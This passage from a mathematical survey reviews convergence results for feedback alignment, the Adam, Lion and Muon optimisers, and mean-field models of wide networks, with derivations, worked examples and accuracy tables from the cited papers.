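Song, Xu and Lafferty (2021), in *Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights*, proved convergence for nonlinear networks with one very wide hidden layer. The network is

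f(x) = Σ v_jψ(w_jᵀx)/√m,

with m hidden units, a smooth bounded activation ψ and squared error on n examples. All forward and feedback weights start as independent standard normal numbers. In the continuous-time version, the vector e of errors follows

e' = −(G + H)e.

The matrix G comes from the output weights and is the same as for backpropagation. The matrix H comes from the hidden weights, and its entries contain v_jr_j, where r_j is the random feedback weight of unit j, instead of backpropagation's v_j². These products have mean zero, so H is close to zero in a wide network. If the smallest eigenvalue of the average of G over random starting weights is at least γ > 0, and m is at least a constant times n⁴ log m/γ⁴, then with high probability every step multiplies the error by at most 1 − ηγ/4.

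For 1,000 examples, n⁴ is already 10¹². A more basic limitation is that the decay comes almost entirely from the output weights. Since G is positive definite from the start, the error would decay exponentially even if the hidden weights stayed fixed. The theorem shows that random feedback does no harm in a very wide network, but it is not evidence that the feedback helps.

In this regime, the output weights do not align with the feedback weights. The cosine of the angle between them is at most of order n/√m, because two random vectors in high dimension are almost perpendicular and the weights barely move. Song and colleagues therefore call "feedback alignment" "a bit of a misnomer".

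Regularisation restores the alignment because a penalty on the output weights shrinks their random starting values, while training adds a component along the feedback weights. For linear networks and nearly orthogonal inputs of similar length, Song and colleagues prove that a penalty applied up to a cutoff time keeps the cosine above a positive constant that does not depend on the width. In simulations with 50 examples and 200 to 12,800 hidden units, alignment without a penalty vanished as the width increased, and stronger penalties produced more alignment. The penalty also slowed training, and when it was held constant, the loss levelled off above zero. On MNIST, the penalty improved alignment and slightly raised the test accuracy.

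### Deep linear networks

Girotti, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2021), in *Convergence Analysis and Implicit Regularization of Feedback Alignment for Deep Linear Networks*, treat linear networks with any number of layers. They assume that the feedback matrices share singular vectors with the data, with positive entries on the diagonal, and that the weights start in the matching diagonal form. The flow then splits into independent chains, one for each component of the data:

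θ_ℓ' = d_ℓ(λ − θ_L⋯θ₁)θ_{ℓ−1}⋯θ₁.

Here λ is the strength of the component, and the d_ℓ are positive feedback constants. With two layers and d₁ = λ = 1, this is the two-weight flow.

Dividing the equation for θ₂ by the equation for θ₁ shows that θ₂ is a quadratic function of θ₁. In the same way, the later θᵢ are polynomials in θ₁. The system therefore reduces to a flow on a line, which converges to a point where the product of the θᵢ equals λ. With two layers, convergence is exponential from almost every starting point. The proof needs no Łojasiewicz inequality, but it assumes that the feedback matrices share singular vectors with the data. A matrix drawn at random would not, so this assumption removes most of the feedback's randomness.

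The starting weights determine which components the network learns first. If K = 0, the error in a component decays at the rate (3/2)(2d₁λ)^(2/3), so doubling λ makes learning about 1.6 times as fast. If K is sufficiently negative, the order can reverse. For example, when d₁ = 1 and K = −3, θ₁ can start at a tiny distance e^(−δ) from its unstable equilibrium. It then takes a time of about 0.35δ to leave that equilibrium for λ = 1 and 0.46δ for λ = 2, so the network learns the weaker component first. Girotti and colleagues call this "anti-regularization". It is undesirable because weak components often consist of noise.

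They also found that feedback alignment learned much faster than gradient descent on linear autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, when the weights started close to zero. With three layers, gradient descent was still near the saddle at zero when the experiment ended.

### Alignment dominance

Each of these proofs uses special equations. Robertson and Koyejo (2024), in *Implicit Regularization in Feedback Alignment Learning Mechanisms for Neural Networks*, instead look for a condition that could apply to any rule u' = −F(u). The loss changes at the rate

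dL/dt = −⟨∇L, F⟩ = −cos ω · ‖∇L‖ · ‖F‖,

where ω is the angle between the update and the gradient. Their condition, (α, β)-alignment dominance, is

⟨∇L, F⟩ ≥ α(L − L*)^β

at every point of the trajectory, where L* is the lowest possible loss and α and β are positive. For F = ∇L and β = 1, this is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality along the trajectory.

The decay of the loss follows by integration. Let L* = 0, so that L' ≤ −αL^β. If β = 1, then L(t) ≤ L(0)e^(−αt). If β > 1, the derivative of L^(1−β) is (1 − β)L^(−β)L', which is at least (β − 1)α. Therefore

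L(t) ≤ [L(0)^(1−β) + (β − 1)αt]^(−1/(β−1)).

Robertson and Koyejo print a different bound for β > 1,

L(t) ≤ [(β − 1)/(αt + (β − 1)/L(0))]^(1/(β−1)).

The two bounds agree at β = 2, where both equal 1/(1/L(0) + αt), but not in general. For β = 3/2 and large t, the printed bound is about 1/(4α²t²), but the loss can be about 4/(α²t²), which is 16 times as large. For β = 3 and L(0) = 4, the printed bound is already wrong at time zero, where it gives 2 although the loss is 4. The error comes from integrating L^(−β) incorrectly in the proof. It does not affect the result on two-layer networks, which uses β = 2.

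Alignment dominance controls the loss but not the length of the path, which the angle condition controls when combined with a Łojasiewicz inequality. For example, in Oja's flow with a rotation term, the function ¼(1 − ‖w‖²)² satisfies alignment dominance with β = 1 and decays exponentially on every trajectory that stays away from the origin, but the weights circle forever.

An upper bound on the weights' speed can close this gap. Under feedback alignment with squared error and bounded weights, every update is proportional to the output error, so ‖F‖ ≤ M√L for some M. The loss then falls by at least (α/M)L^(β−1/2) per unit of distance the weights travel. If β < 3/2, the path has finite length, so the weights converge to a point. The output weights alone are enough for Song and colleagues' wide networks to satisfy alignment dominance with β = 1, so the argument applies to them.

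The condition also requires more than the angle condition. It rules out training stopping at any loss above L*, so it excludes poor local minima and saddles by assumption. It must also hold along the whole trajectory, while the angle condition matters only near the limit set. In the two-weight network, the run from a = −0.4 and b = −2 violates the condition at first, because the loss rises, but still ends at zero loss.

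### A conservation law

To verify alignment dominance, one has to know something about the weights at all later times. Robertson and Koyejo obtain this from a conserved quantity. For a hidden unit j of a ReLU or leaky ReLU network, let w_j be its incoming weights, v_j its outgoing weights and r_j the corresponding feedback weights. (A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small positive slope instead of setting them to zero.) Under the flow of feedback alignment,

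⟨v_j, r_j⟩ − ½‖w_j‖² stays constant.

To derive this for a single example, let h be the input to the unit's layer, z = ⟨w_j, h⟩ the input to the unit, and δ the error signal of the next layer. The flow is

v_j' = −φ(z)δ, w_j' = −⟨r_j, δ⟩φ'(z)h.

The inner products are ⟨r_j, v_j'⟩ = −φ(z)⟨r_j, δ⟩ and ⟨w_j, w_j'⟩ = −⟨r_j, δ⟩φ'(z)z. They are equal for any loss function because φ(z) = zφ'(z) for both activations, and they remain equal after averaging over examples. In the two-weight network the conserved quantity is b − ½a², and in Lillicrap and colleagues' linear networks it is half a diagonal entry of C.

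If a unit's incoming weights grow, its outgoing weights therefore move towards its feedback weights. Suppose a network has one output, v_j and r_j both start at 1, and ‖w_j‖ starts below √2. Then v_j(t) = 1 + ½‖w_j(t)‖² − ½‖w_j(0)‖², which stays positive. For m hidden units, this keeps the cosine between the output and feedback weights above 1/√m. This guarantee is weak for wide layers, since with 100 units it allows an angle of 84°.

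The conservation law is exact only for the flow. Robertson and Koyejo trained two-layer networks on 4,000 MNIST images, with 20% of the labels wrong, and divided the conserved quantity by its initial value, so exact conservation would have kept it at 1. The mean deviation was 1.5 with 15 hidden units and 0.01 with 200.

### Convergence of a two-layer classifier

The conservation law yields alignment dominance for one class of nonlinear networks. Let f(x) = Σ v_jφ(w_jᵀx), with a leaky ReLU whose smaller slope is c < 1. The labels y_i are 1 or −1, and the loss is the mean of ℓ_i = e^(−y_i f(x_i)) over n examples. The output weights follow their gradient, so their part of ⟨∇L, F⟩ is a square and cannot be negative. The part from the hidden weights is

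(1/n²) Σ_{i,k} ℓ_iℓ_k⟨y_ix_i, y_kx_k⟩ Σ_j v_jr_jφ'(w_jᵀx_i)φ'(w_jᵀx_k).

With the starting weights above, every product v_jr_j stays above a positive constant. Now assume that ⟨y_ix_i, y_kx_k⟩ ≥ γ > 0 for every pair of examples. Each slope is at least c, so

⟨∇L, F⟩ ≥ γc²(Σ_j v_jr_j)L².

This is alignment dominance with β = 2, and the loss falls at least as fast as a constant times 1/t. Robertson and Koyejo also prove the result for nearly orthogonal data, where each example's squared length exceeds n times the largest overlap between two examples.

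The data assumption makes the task easy. Two examples from the same class must have a positive inner product and two from different classes a negative one, so the linear classifier with weights Σ y_kx_k already separates the classes. With the starting weights used, all output weights stay positive, so f remains a convex function of the input and can never label a point positive if it lies between two negative ones.

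The exponential loss has no minimum, so the weights do not converge to a point. Even the direction of the full weight vector carries little information, because the conservation law makes v_j grow like ½‖w_j‖² and the hidden weights become negligible relative to the output weights. Under gradient flow, the squared norms of the two layers instead grow by equal amounts.

### Better alignment, better accuracy

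Robertson and Koyejo tested two variants that increase alignment. AdaFA sets the feedback weights equal to the initial forward weights and then keeps them fixed. Sign-FA uses the current sign of every forward weight as its feedback weight. If the weights are normally distributed with mean zero, the cosine between them and their signs is √(2/π), or about 0.80. They trained the convolutional network LeNet on subsets of CIFAR-100 and the deeper ResNet-18 on subsets of Tiny-ImageNet. The mean accuracies, in per cent, were:

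| Rule | CIFAR-100: 10 / 25 / 50 classes | Tiny-ImageNet: 10 / 25 / 50 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | 55.2 / 39.7 / 32.6 | 49.6 / 40.1 / 30.9 |
| AdaFA | 61.6 / 42.9 / 34.1 | 51.6 / 35.3 / 31.0 |
| Sign-FA | 74.1 / 58.9 / 48.9 | 64.9 / 53.0 / 47.7 |
| Gradient descent | 75.8 / 60.1 / 50.6 | 67.5 / 55.9 / 53.4 |

Sign-FA comes within two points of gradient descent on CIFAR-100 and within six on Tiny-ImageNet. But its backward pass needs the sign of every forward weight, which brings back part of the original problem. Good initial alignment alone helps much less. Its advantage on CIFAR-100 shrinks from 6.4 points with 10 classes to 1.5 with 50, and on Tiny-ImageNet with 25 classes AdaFA does worse than random feedback. The convergence theorem does not cover any of these networks, which are deep and have many outputs.

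### High alignment, poor performance

In other experiments, better alignment did not lead to better learning. Chu and Bacho (2023), in *Random Feedback Alignment Algorithms to train Neural Networks*, trained the same tanh network on MNIST from three kinds of starting weights: random weights, random weights with the signs of the feedback weights, and scaled copies of the feedback weights. The unaligned start gave the best accuracy. They also report, without showing the data, that networks whose weights all started at 1 or −1 stayed almost perfectly aligned throughout training and learned nothing. Weights of that size probably saturate the tanh units, which makes φ' and therefore the updates nearly zero. When ‖∇L‖ and ‖F‖ are tiny, the loss barely falls even if the cosine is near 1.

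In another experiment, they trained one network by backpropagation and another by feedback alignment, then swapped the networks' weights after 25,000 updates. Backpropagation stayed at the solution that feedback alignment had found. When feedback alignment started from the backpropagation solution, accuracy dropped at once and the weights moved away, as they do from the point (−½, −2) in the two-weight network.

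Chu and Bacho conclude that positive alignment in every layer is necessary for a solution to be stable but not sufficient for good performance. Requiring it in every layer is too strict. In the two-weight network, the point (−2, −½) is stable although the hidden layer's alignment is negative, because only the sum over all layers has to be positive.

Hao, Wan and Zhai (2026), in *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss*, compared trained networks with a baseline whose middle layers keep their random starting weights. On CIFAR-10, a network with two residual blocks reached 60.7% accuracy with backpropagation, 34.5% with feedback alignment and 29.7% with direct feedback alignment, while the baseline reached 34.9%. Training the middle layers with either feedback rule was no better than leaving them untrained, even though the average cosines with the true gradient were 0.48 for feedback alignment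 and 0.19 for direct feedback alignment. The gap was much larger on a small vision transformer, where the baseline reached 57.0%, feedback alignment 16.3% and direct feedback alignment 25.6%.

They also compared four rules with a penalty on the size of each block's output. The rule with the highest cosine in the deep layers (0.68) reached 36.0%, while another with a cosine of 0.32 reached 45.3%.

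Without that penalty, the convergence theorems' assumption of bounded weights looks doubtful. In a four-block network trained with direct feedback alignment, the norm of the last hidden state grew from about 10² to 10⁸ in 100 epochs. Each block normalises its input, so growth this large must come from the weights. Meanwhile, the true gradient at that layer shrank to about 10⁻⁹, too small for the software to compute a meaningful cosine.

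### Depth and learned feedback

Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026), in *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, offer an explanation for the failures in deep convolutional networks. They measured how many independent directions 100 successive updates of a layer cover. The number was close to 100 for backpropagation but fell to 12 for feedback alignment. The weights then change in too few directions to align with the feedback. The optimiser Muon, which gives all directions of an update equal size, raised the accuracy of a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 58.3% to 69.8%. On ImageNet, AlexNet trained with feedback alignment alone reached 0.1% accuracy, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Normalising the activity of each layer raised this to 11.3%, and adding Muon raised it to 20.2%.

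Another approach is to let the feedback weights learn as well. *Back-propagation without weight transport*, by John Kolen and Jordan Pollack, proposed such a rule in 1994. It gives the forward and feedback weights the same updates and the same decay:

V' = D − κV, B' = Dᵀ − κB,

where D is the update that both connections can compute from local signals. Subtracting gives (B − Vᵀ)' = −κ(B − Vᵀ), so the mismatch shrinks like e^(−κt) whatever the data are. The flow is then the gradient flow of a loss with a weight penalty, plus an error that decays exponentially. If the network is analytic and its weights stay bounded, the result of Huang and Takáč on fading errors proves that they converge to a point. Fixed random feedback has no comparable theorem for general deep networks.

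*Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen-Pollack Feedback Alignment* (2026) applies a direct version of the Kolen-Pollack rule to predictive coding, in which each layer learns from the difference between its activity and a prediction of it. It derives the exponential decay for the feedback from the output to the last hidden layer. The feedback matrices for earlier layers approach an approximation of the product of transposed forward weights, up to a pseudoinverse (a generalised matrix inverse).

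Learned feedback can also succeed where fixed feedback fails. *A Variational Latent Equilibrium for Learning in Neuronal Circuits* (2026) trains a chain of two nonlinear neurons, with initial weights −1 and −2, to imitate a second chain with weights 1 and 2. The task has only one solution. Feedback alignment with wrongly initialised feedback did not converge, but the network reached the solution when its feedback weights could learn.

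## Adam, Lion and Muon, 2018–2026

Developers of large language models rarely use plain gradient descent. Dereich, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Adam symmetry theorem*, list the optimisers of prominent models whose developers disclosed them. Every entry is a variant of Adam, of AdamW (Adam with weight decay) or of Muon. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square:

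m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

Adam then changes the weight by −ηm/(√v + ε), where ε is a small constant, often 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. It also corrects m and v for starting at zero, which matters only early in training. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, who proposed the method in 2014, recommended β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Many language models use β₂ = 0.95.

### An energy for the noise-free flow

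Suppose first that g is the exact gradient ∇L. If one step counts as a time η, Adam becomes the flow

u' = −m/(√v + ε), m' = a(∇L − m), v' = b(∇L² − v),

where a = (1 − β₁)/η, b = (1 − β₂)/η, and all operations act on each coordinate separately. The loss can rise along this flow, because m still contains old gradients after the slope has changed sign. A better candidate for a Lyapunov function is

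E = L + (1/2a) Σ m_i²/(√v_i + ε).

When we differentiate E, the products of m_i and g_i = ∂L/∂u_i cancel, which leaves

dE/dt = −Σ m_i²/(√v_i + ε)² · [ε + (1 − b/4a)√v_i + (b/4a)g_i²/√v_i].

If b ≤ 4a, no term in the bracket is negative, so E never increases. In Adam's parameters, the condition is 1 − β₂ ≤ 4(1 − β₁). The usual settings, β₁ = 0.9 with β₂ = 0.999 or 0.95, satisfy it because the left side is 0.001 or 0.05 and the right side is 0.4. Setting β₁ = 0.99 and β₂ = 0.95 violates it, since the left side is 0.05 and the right side is 0.04.

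The 4 comes from comparing two decay rates. Where the loss is flat, the gradient is zero, so m² shrinks like e^(−2at) and √v like e^(−bt/2). If ε is negligible, the ratio m²/√v in the energy grows when b > 4a.

As with the heavy ball, E stands still whenever m = 0, and a small correction removes this problem. On a bounded region, W = E − δ⟨∇L, m⟩ satisfies

dW/dt ≤ −k(‖m‖² + ‖∇L‖²)

for small enough δ and some k > 0, and the speed of the weights is at most ‖m‖/ε. If L is analytic and v starts positive, the argument for momentum methods then carries over, and every bounded trajectory converges to a single critical point. The constants are terrible, however. With ε = 10⁻⁸ and gradients and curvatures of about 1, δ has to be of order 10⁻¹⁶, so the bound on the length of the path has no practical value.

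### What the flow theorems assume

Barakat and Bianchi (2018), in *Convergence and Dynamical Behavior of the ADAM Algorithm for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, proved convergence for a flow that depends on the noise only through its variance. They let β₁ and β₂ approach 1 as the step size shrinks, so that a and b stay fixed. The noise in m then averages out, but v follows the mean squared gradient S(u) instead of ∇L², and S(u) includes the variance of the noise. Their corrected energy has an extra term, δ‖S(u) − v‖², because v can keep moving after the weights have stopped.

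If b ≤ 4a and the loss tends to infinity in every direction, the trajectory stays bounded. If the loss values at critical points also contain no interval, the weights approach the set of critical points. If L also satisfies a Łojasiewicz inequality, the weights converge to a single point, at the same rates as for gradient flow. Because Adam corrects for starting its averages at zero, the loss also never exceeds its initial value.

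Barakat and Bianchi's theorem requires S to be positive everywhere, which means that no weights make every example's gradient zero. It therefore excludes networks that fit all their training data exactly.

Their conclusions about the noisy algorithm itself are weaker. With a small constant step size, the weights spend most of their time near critical points. With shrinking steps, and with β₁ and β₂ rising to 1 at a matching rate, each bounded run approaches the set of critical points. It converges to a single point if there are at most countably many critical points, but a network with a continuum of minima does not meet that condition.

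Belotto da Silva and Gazeau (2018), in *A general system of differential equations to model first order adaptive algorithms*, studied the noise-free flow with coefficients that may vary over time, and with √(v + ε) in place of √v + ε. They use the same kind of energy, and for constant coefficients their condition is again b ≤ 4a. The journal version, *An Ode to Model First-Order Adaptive Algorithms*, proves that the gradient tends to zero and that the trajectories approach the set of critical points. For convex losses, Belotto da Silva and Gazeau found that with the standard settings, dividing by √v makes convergence to the minimum slower than with gradient descent. They suggest that Adam's speed in deep learning comes from the shape of network losses or from how the weights are initialized.

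The condition b ≤ 4a can be relaxed when gradients are bounded. If no gradient entry exceeds G in size and √v starts below G, the bracket in dE/dt stays non-negative for b up to 4a(1 + ε/G). Huffman and Cohen (2026), in *Long-Time Behavior of Zero-Noise Mean-Field Adam*, use a condition on a, b, ε and G for infinitely many neurons and show that it is sharp. Under this condition, the distribution of the neurons' parameters approaches the set of equilibria. Individual neurons converge if a Łojasiewicz-type inequality for distributions also holds. Adding noise to the momentum keeps the system away from these equilibria and rules out many natural Lyapunov functions.

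### Fixed averages and shrinking steps

In practice β₁ and β₂ stay fixed while the learning rate falls. Measured in the time of the flow, a and b then tend to infinity, and m and v follow the current gradient almost instantly. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, accordingly approximate Adam with exact gradients and small steps by

u_i' = −g_i/√(g_i² + ε).

This is a gradient flow with a positive factor in each coordinate, so if the loss is analytic, bounded trajectories converge to a point by the proof for analytic neural networks.

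Ibragimov and Jentzen (2026), in *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods*, proved point convergence for the actual steps of Adam with exact gradients. Their result holds for any fixed β₁ and β₂ below 1, with no counterpart of the condition b ≤ 4a. The theorem assumes analytic activations, weights that stay bounded, and step sizes that shrink like n^(−ν) with ¾ < ν ≤ 1. It also covers ten other optimisers, including RMSprop and AMSGrad.

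The guaranteed rate is slow. The loss gap is at most a constant divided by the sum of j^(−ν) over steps j up to n. For ν = 0.8, this sum grows like n^(0.2), so halving the bound takes 32 times as many steps.

The regime the theorem describes can also begin very late. Near a critical point, √v falls below ε, and Adam becomes gradient descent with momentum and step size η/ε. For β₁ = 0.9, this is stable at a minimum with curvature S only if Sη/ε < 38. With ε = 10⁻⁸, S = 100 and η = 0.001n^(−0.8), this condition is met only after about 6 million steps. Before then, oscillations keep v from vanishing.

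### The Adam vector field

With noisy gradients and fixed β₁ and β₂, Adam generally moves toward a point other than the optimum. Sashank Reddi and colleagues showed in 2018 that for any β₁ < √β₂ there is a convex problem on which a slightly modified Adam fails to converge to the optimum. *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (Dereich and Jentzen, 2024) identified the flow that Adam follows instead of gradient flow.

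When the steps are tiny, the weights hardly move while m and v forget their past many times over. Adam therefore moves, on average, along

f_i(u) = −E[m_i/(√v_i + ε)],

where m_i and v_i are the running averages of infinitely many independent gradient samples, all taken at the same weights u. Dereich and Jentzen call f the Adam vector field. If v were constant, f would be zero exactly where the mean gradient is zero. But a large gradient sample enters both averages, so it shrinks the very steps in which it has the most influence.

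An example is a single weight u that estimates the mean of data equal to 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The loss is the mean of ½(u − X)², and its minimum is at u = 0.1. At this minimum, the gradient is 0.1 on nine samples out of ten and −0.9 on the tenth, and these cancel on average. In Adam, the rare −0.9 also raises v, so it pushes the weight up by less than the nine small gradients push it down. The field is therefore zero only at a point below 0.1. Without any averaging, Adam would use only the sign of each gradient (for negligible ε) and move towards 0, the median of the data.

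The size of the shift follows from an expansion by Dereich and Jentzen for β₂ near 1. Let σ² be the mean of g² and μ₃ the mean of g³. If ε is negligible, the field is zero where the mean gradient is approximately

κμ₃/(2σ²), with κ = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)/(1 − β₁β₂).

In the example μ₃ = −0.072 and σ² = 0.09, so the weight ends about 0.4κ below the minimum. Averaging over a batch of M samples divides the shift by M, because it makes the noise more symmetric. For β₁ = 0.9, the shifts are roughly:

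| β₂ | Batch of 1 | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.0004 | 0.00001 |
| 0.95 | 0.014 | 0.0004 |

The shift vanishes as β₂ approaches 1, which is why the theorem of Barakat and Bianchi leads to true critical points.

For such quadratic losses with bounded data, Dereich and Jentzen proved that the weights converge with probability one to a single point whose distance from the minimum is at most a constant times 1/M. The batch must be large enough, β₁ must be below √β₂, and the learning rate must fall to zero slowly, for example like n^(−r) with r < 1. Their proof relies on the field pulling nearby trajectories together, as in contraction theory, and uses neither a Lyapunov function nor a Łojasiewicz inequality.

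Dereich and colleagues then settled the case of data with two possible values, which includes the example above. Adam reaches the minimum for every batch size if and only if the data are symmetric, so the two values must be equally likely. For strongly convex losses and bounded runs, they bound the typical distance to the minimum, for large enough batches, by

C(1 − β₂)/M + C′√η_n.

SGD has only the second term, which tends to zero with the learning rate η_n. For M = 32 and β₂ = 0.95, the factor (1 − β₂)/M is 1/640. If the two constants are similar, the first term exceeds the second only when the learning rate falls below 1/409,600, or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. DeepSeek-V3 finished training above this threshold, at a learning rate of 7.3 × 10⁻⁶, and language models usually train on much larger batches, which lower the threshold further. The shift is therefore probably a minor source of error in such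 training, although it means that Adam does not exactly minimise the loss.

The follow-up paper *Asymptotic stability properties and a priori bounds for Adam* (Dereich, Graeber and colleagues, 2025) shows that Adam stays bounded on certain quadratic problems when β₁² < β₂, so there is no need to assume boundedness for those problems. A second follow-up, *Central limit theorem for the averaged Adam optimizer* (2026), studies the average of Adam's successive weights. The average fluctuates less than the weights but is still centred on a zero of the Adam vector field, so averaging does not remove the shift.

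None of these results proves that noisy Adam converges on a general network. In more than one dimension, the Adam vector field need not be a gradient, so a Łojasiewicz argument would first require a Lyapunov function for that field.

### When every example fits

The shift disappears if the network can fit every training example exactly, because at an exact fit every gradient sample is zero, and so is the Adam vector field. Dereich, Jentzen and Kassing (2025), in *ODE approximation for the Adam algorithm*, treat this overparametrised case and show that the loss is a Lyapunov function for Adam's flow in a neighbourhood of the global minima. A run that keeps returning to such a neighbourhood approaches the set of global minima.

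The Lyapunov function is plausible because, near the minima, all gradient samples are much smaller than ε, so √v has little effect and f is approximately −∇L/ε. This is the gradient flow of the loss, sped up by a factor of 1/ε. If L also satisfies a local Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, the flow there has finite length and converges to a point. But with ε = 10⁻⁸, the approximation holds only where the gradients are below about 10⁻⁸, and ordinary training may never reach that region.

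### Lion and the box

Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, separately from the gradient update. With gradient descent it has the same effect as the penalty ½λ‖u‖² on the loss. With Lion, an optimiser that Google researchers found in 2023 by automated search, it acts as a constraint. In its simplest form, Lion has the flow

m' = ∇L − m, u' = −sign(m) − λu.

The sign term never exceeds 1 in size, so any excess of |u_i| over 1/λ decays at least as fast as e^(−λt). The weights therefore approach the box where every |u_i| is at most 1/λ, and weights that start in the box stay there.

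Lizhang Chen, Bo Liu, Kaizhao Liang and Qiang Liu found a Lyapunov function for Lion. Inside the box, for the flow above, it is

H = L(u) + Σ(|m_i| + λm_iu_i).

No term of the sum can be negative there, because λ|u_i| ≤ 1. Differentiating H, the terms with ∇L cancel, and what remains is

dH/dt = −(1 + λ) Σ(|m_i| + λm_iu_i) ≤ 0.

The sum is zero only if, for each weight, either m_i = 0 or the weight is at the edge of the box with m_i pushing it outwards. At an equilibrium, m = ∇L, so these are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a minimum of L within the box.

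For L = ½(u − 3)² and λ = 1, Lion ends at the edge, u = 1, whereas a penalty would give 1.5. If the minimum is at 0.5 instead, Lion reaches it exactly, whereas a penalty would give 0.25. For Lion to stay at 0.5, the sign in its update has to alternate so that its average cancels the decay. The flow represents this by letting sign(0) take any value between −1 and 1.

LaSalle's principle, applied to H, can show that the flow approaches a set of such states, but not that it converges to one of them. The finite-length argument fails because the weights can move far while H barely decreases. In a direction where the loss is flat, as at the minima of wide networks, m decays like e^(−t) without changing sign, so sign(m) drives the weight to the edge of the box. During this motion H decreases by at most 2|m|, which can be arbitrarily small.

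*Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) analyzes the discrete, noisy algorithm. It measures the violation of the KKT conditions by ‖∇L‖₁ + λ⟨∇L, u⟩, which is the sum from H with m replaced by the gradient. With suitable starting weights, this quantity shrinks as √d·K^(−1/4) for d weights and K steps, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. The result concerns the gradient and does not rule out the weights drifting.

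When noise dominates the gradient, as it often does late in training, Lion's weight decay behaves more like a penalty than a box constraint. Suppose that in the example with minimum 0.5, m has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The average of sign(m) is then roughly proportional to the mean gradient, and the balance with weight decay moves to u ≈ 0.22, close to the 0.25 that the penalty gives.

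AdamW is similar. At an equilibrium with exact gradients, g_i/(|g_i| + ε) = −λu_i, so a weight halfway to 1/λ has a gradient of size ε, which is practically zero. With noisy gradients, Dereich and Jentzen's bounds on Adam's update imply that AdamW's weights eventually stay below about 1.2/λ for β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, and below 7.3/λ for β₂ = 0.999. Weight decay therefore keeps the weights bounded, which theorems about plain Adam have to assume, but it also changes the points at which training can stop.

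### Muon and the spectral norm

Muon treats the averaged gradient of a weight matrix as a matrix M. It writes M as UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, and uses the update UVᵀ, in which all non-zero singular values become 1. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) extends the Lyapunov function for Lion to this case. The sum of singular values ‖M‖_* replaces Σ|m_i|, and for a weight matrix W the function becomes

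H = L(W) + ‖M‖_* + λ⟨M, W⟩.

The same calculation shows that H never increases while the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value, is at most 1/λ. Muon with weight decay is therefore a method for minimizing the loss under a bound on how much each layer can stretch its input. The general proof covers updates that are gradients of a smooth convex function. Lion and Muon do not quite meet this condition, because the sign and UVᵀ jump where an entry or a singular value passes through zero, so the discrete methods need separate proofs.

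One such approach identifies Muon with an older algorithm. We can rewrite a step with weight decay as

W ← (1 − ηλ)W + ηλ(−UVᵀ/λ).

The matrix −UVᵀ/λ minimises ⟨M, S⟩ among all matrices S with spectral norm at most 1/λ, and W moves a fraction ηλ of the way towards it. This is the Frank–Wolfe method, which minimises a function over a convex set by repeatedly stepping towards the point in the set that minimises a linear approximation of the function. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) credits this observation to Sfyraki and Wang. The usual measure of progress for Frank–Wolfe, (‖∇L‖_* + λ⟨∇L, W⟩)/λ, is the extra term in H divided by λ, with ∇L in place of M.

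The step also shows that W stays within the bound if it starts there and η ≤ 1/λ. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) proves that the weights remain bounded under this condition, and it bounds the gradient over T steps by terms of order

1/(ηT) + √((1 − β)/B) + η,

where β is the momentum coefficient and B the batch size. Only the first term vanishes as training goes on, so for fixed settings the theorem guarantees a small gradient but neither a limit for the weights nor an approach to a set of critical points. The order of the bound is the same with and without weight decay.

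Without weight decay, Muon's update does not limit the size of the weights, and researchers have observed that the spectral norms drift upwards during training. In *Muown*, Kai Lion, Florian Hübler and colleagues (2026) trace the drift to the lengths of the matrix rows rather than to the alignment between rows, which stays under control. Their variant of Muon updates the row lengths separately, which avoids the drift and makes training less sensitive to the choice of weight decay.

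## Networks of infinite depth or width, 2018–2026

The output of a two-layer network with m neurons can take the form of an average,

f(x) = (1/m) Σ φ(x, u_i),

where u_i contains all the weights of neuron i and φ(x, u) is the contribution of a neuron with weights u. Reordering the neurons changes nothing, so the output depends only on the distribution μ of the neurons in weight space, and f(x) = ∫φ(x, u)dμ(u). This formula also makes sense for a continuous μ, which represents a network of infinite width.

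Theorists like this description because the output is linear in μ, so a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in μ. For example, linear neurons with weights (a, b) and target 1 have the loss (∫ab dμ − 1)², which is convex in μ even though (ab − 1)² is not convex in (a, b). But convexity in μ describes how the loss behaves along mixtures of distributions. Moving towards a mixture means removing neurons in one place and creating them in another, whereas training only moves existing neurons.

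### Gradient flow for distributions

Let F(μ) be the loss, and let F'(μ)(u) be its rate of change when one adds a small mass of neurons with weights u. In training, each neuron moves downhill on F', with u' = −∇F'(μ)(u). The distribution then follows

∂μ/∂t = div(μ∇F'(μ)),

the Wasserstein gradient flow of F. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest root-mean-square distance that neurons must travel to turn one into the other. The flow's speed in this distance is the root-mean-square speed of the neurons, and F falls at the square of this speed, as in an ordinary gradient flow.

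Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, proved that the gradient flow of m neurons approaches this flow as m grows, if time is rescaled so that each neuron's speed doesn't depend on m. The factor 1/m in the output matters because with 1/√m, the scaling in the earlier results on wide networks, each neuron barely moves.

A distribution is stationary if ∇F' is zero wherever there are neurons. For a convex loss, a global minimum also requires F' to be zero at the neurons and non-negative everywhere else. If all the linear neurons are at the origin, then F' = −2ab. Its gradient is zero there, so the flow does not move, even though adding neurons at a = b = 1 would lower the loss.

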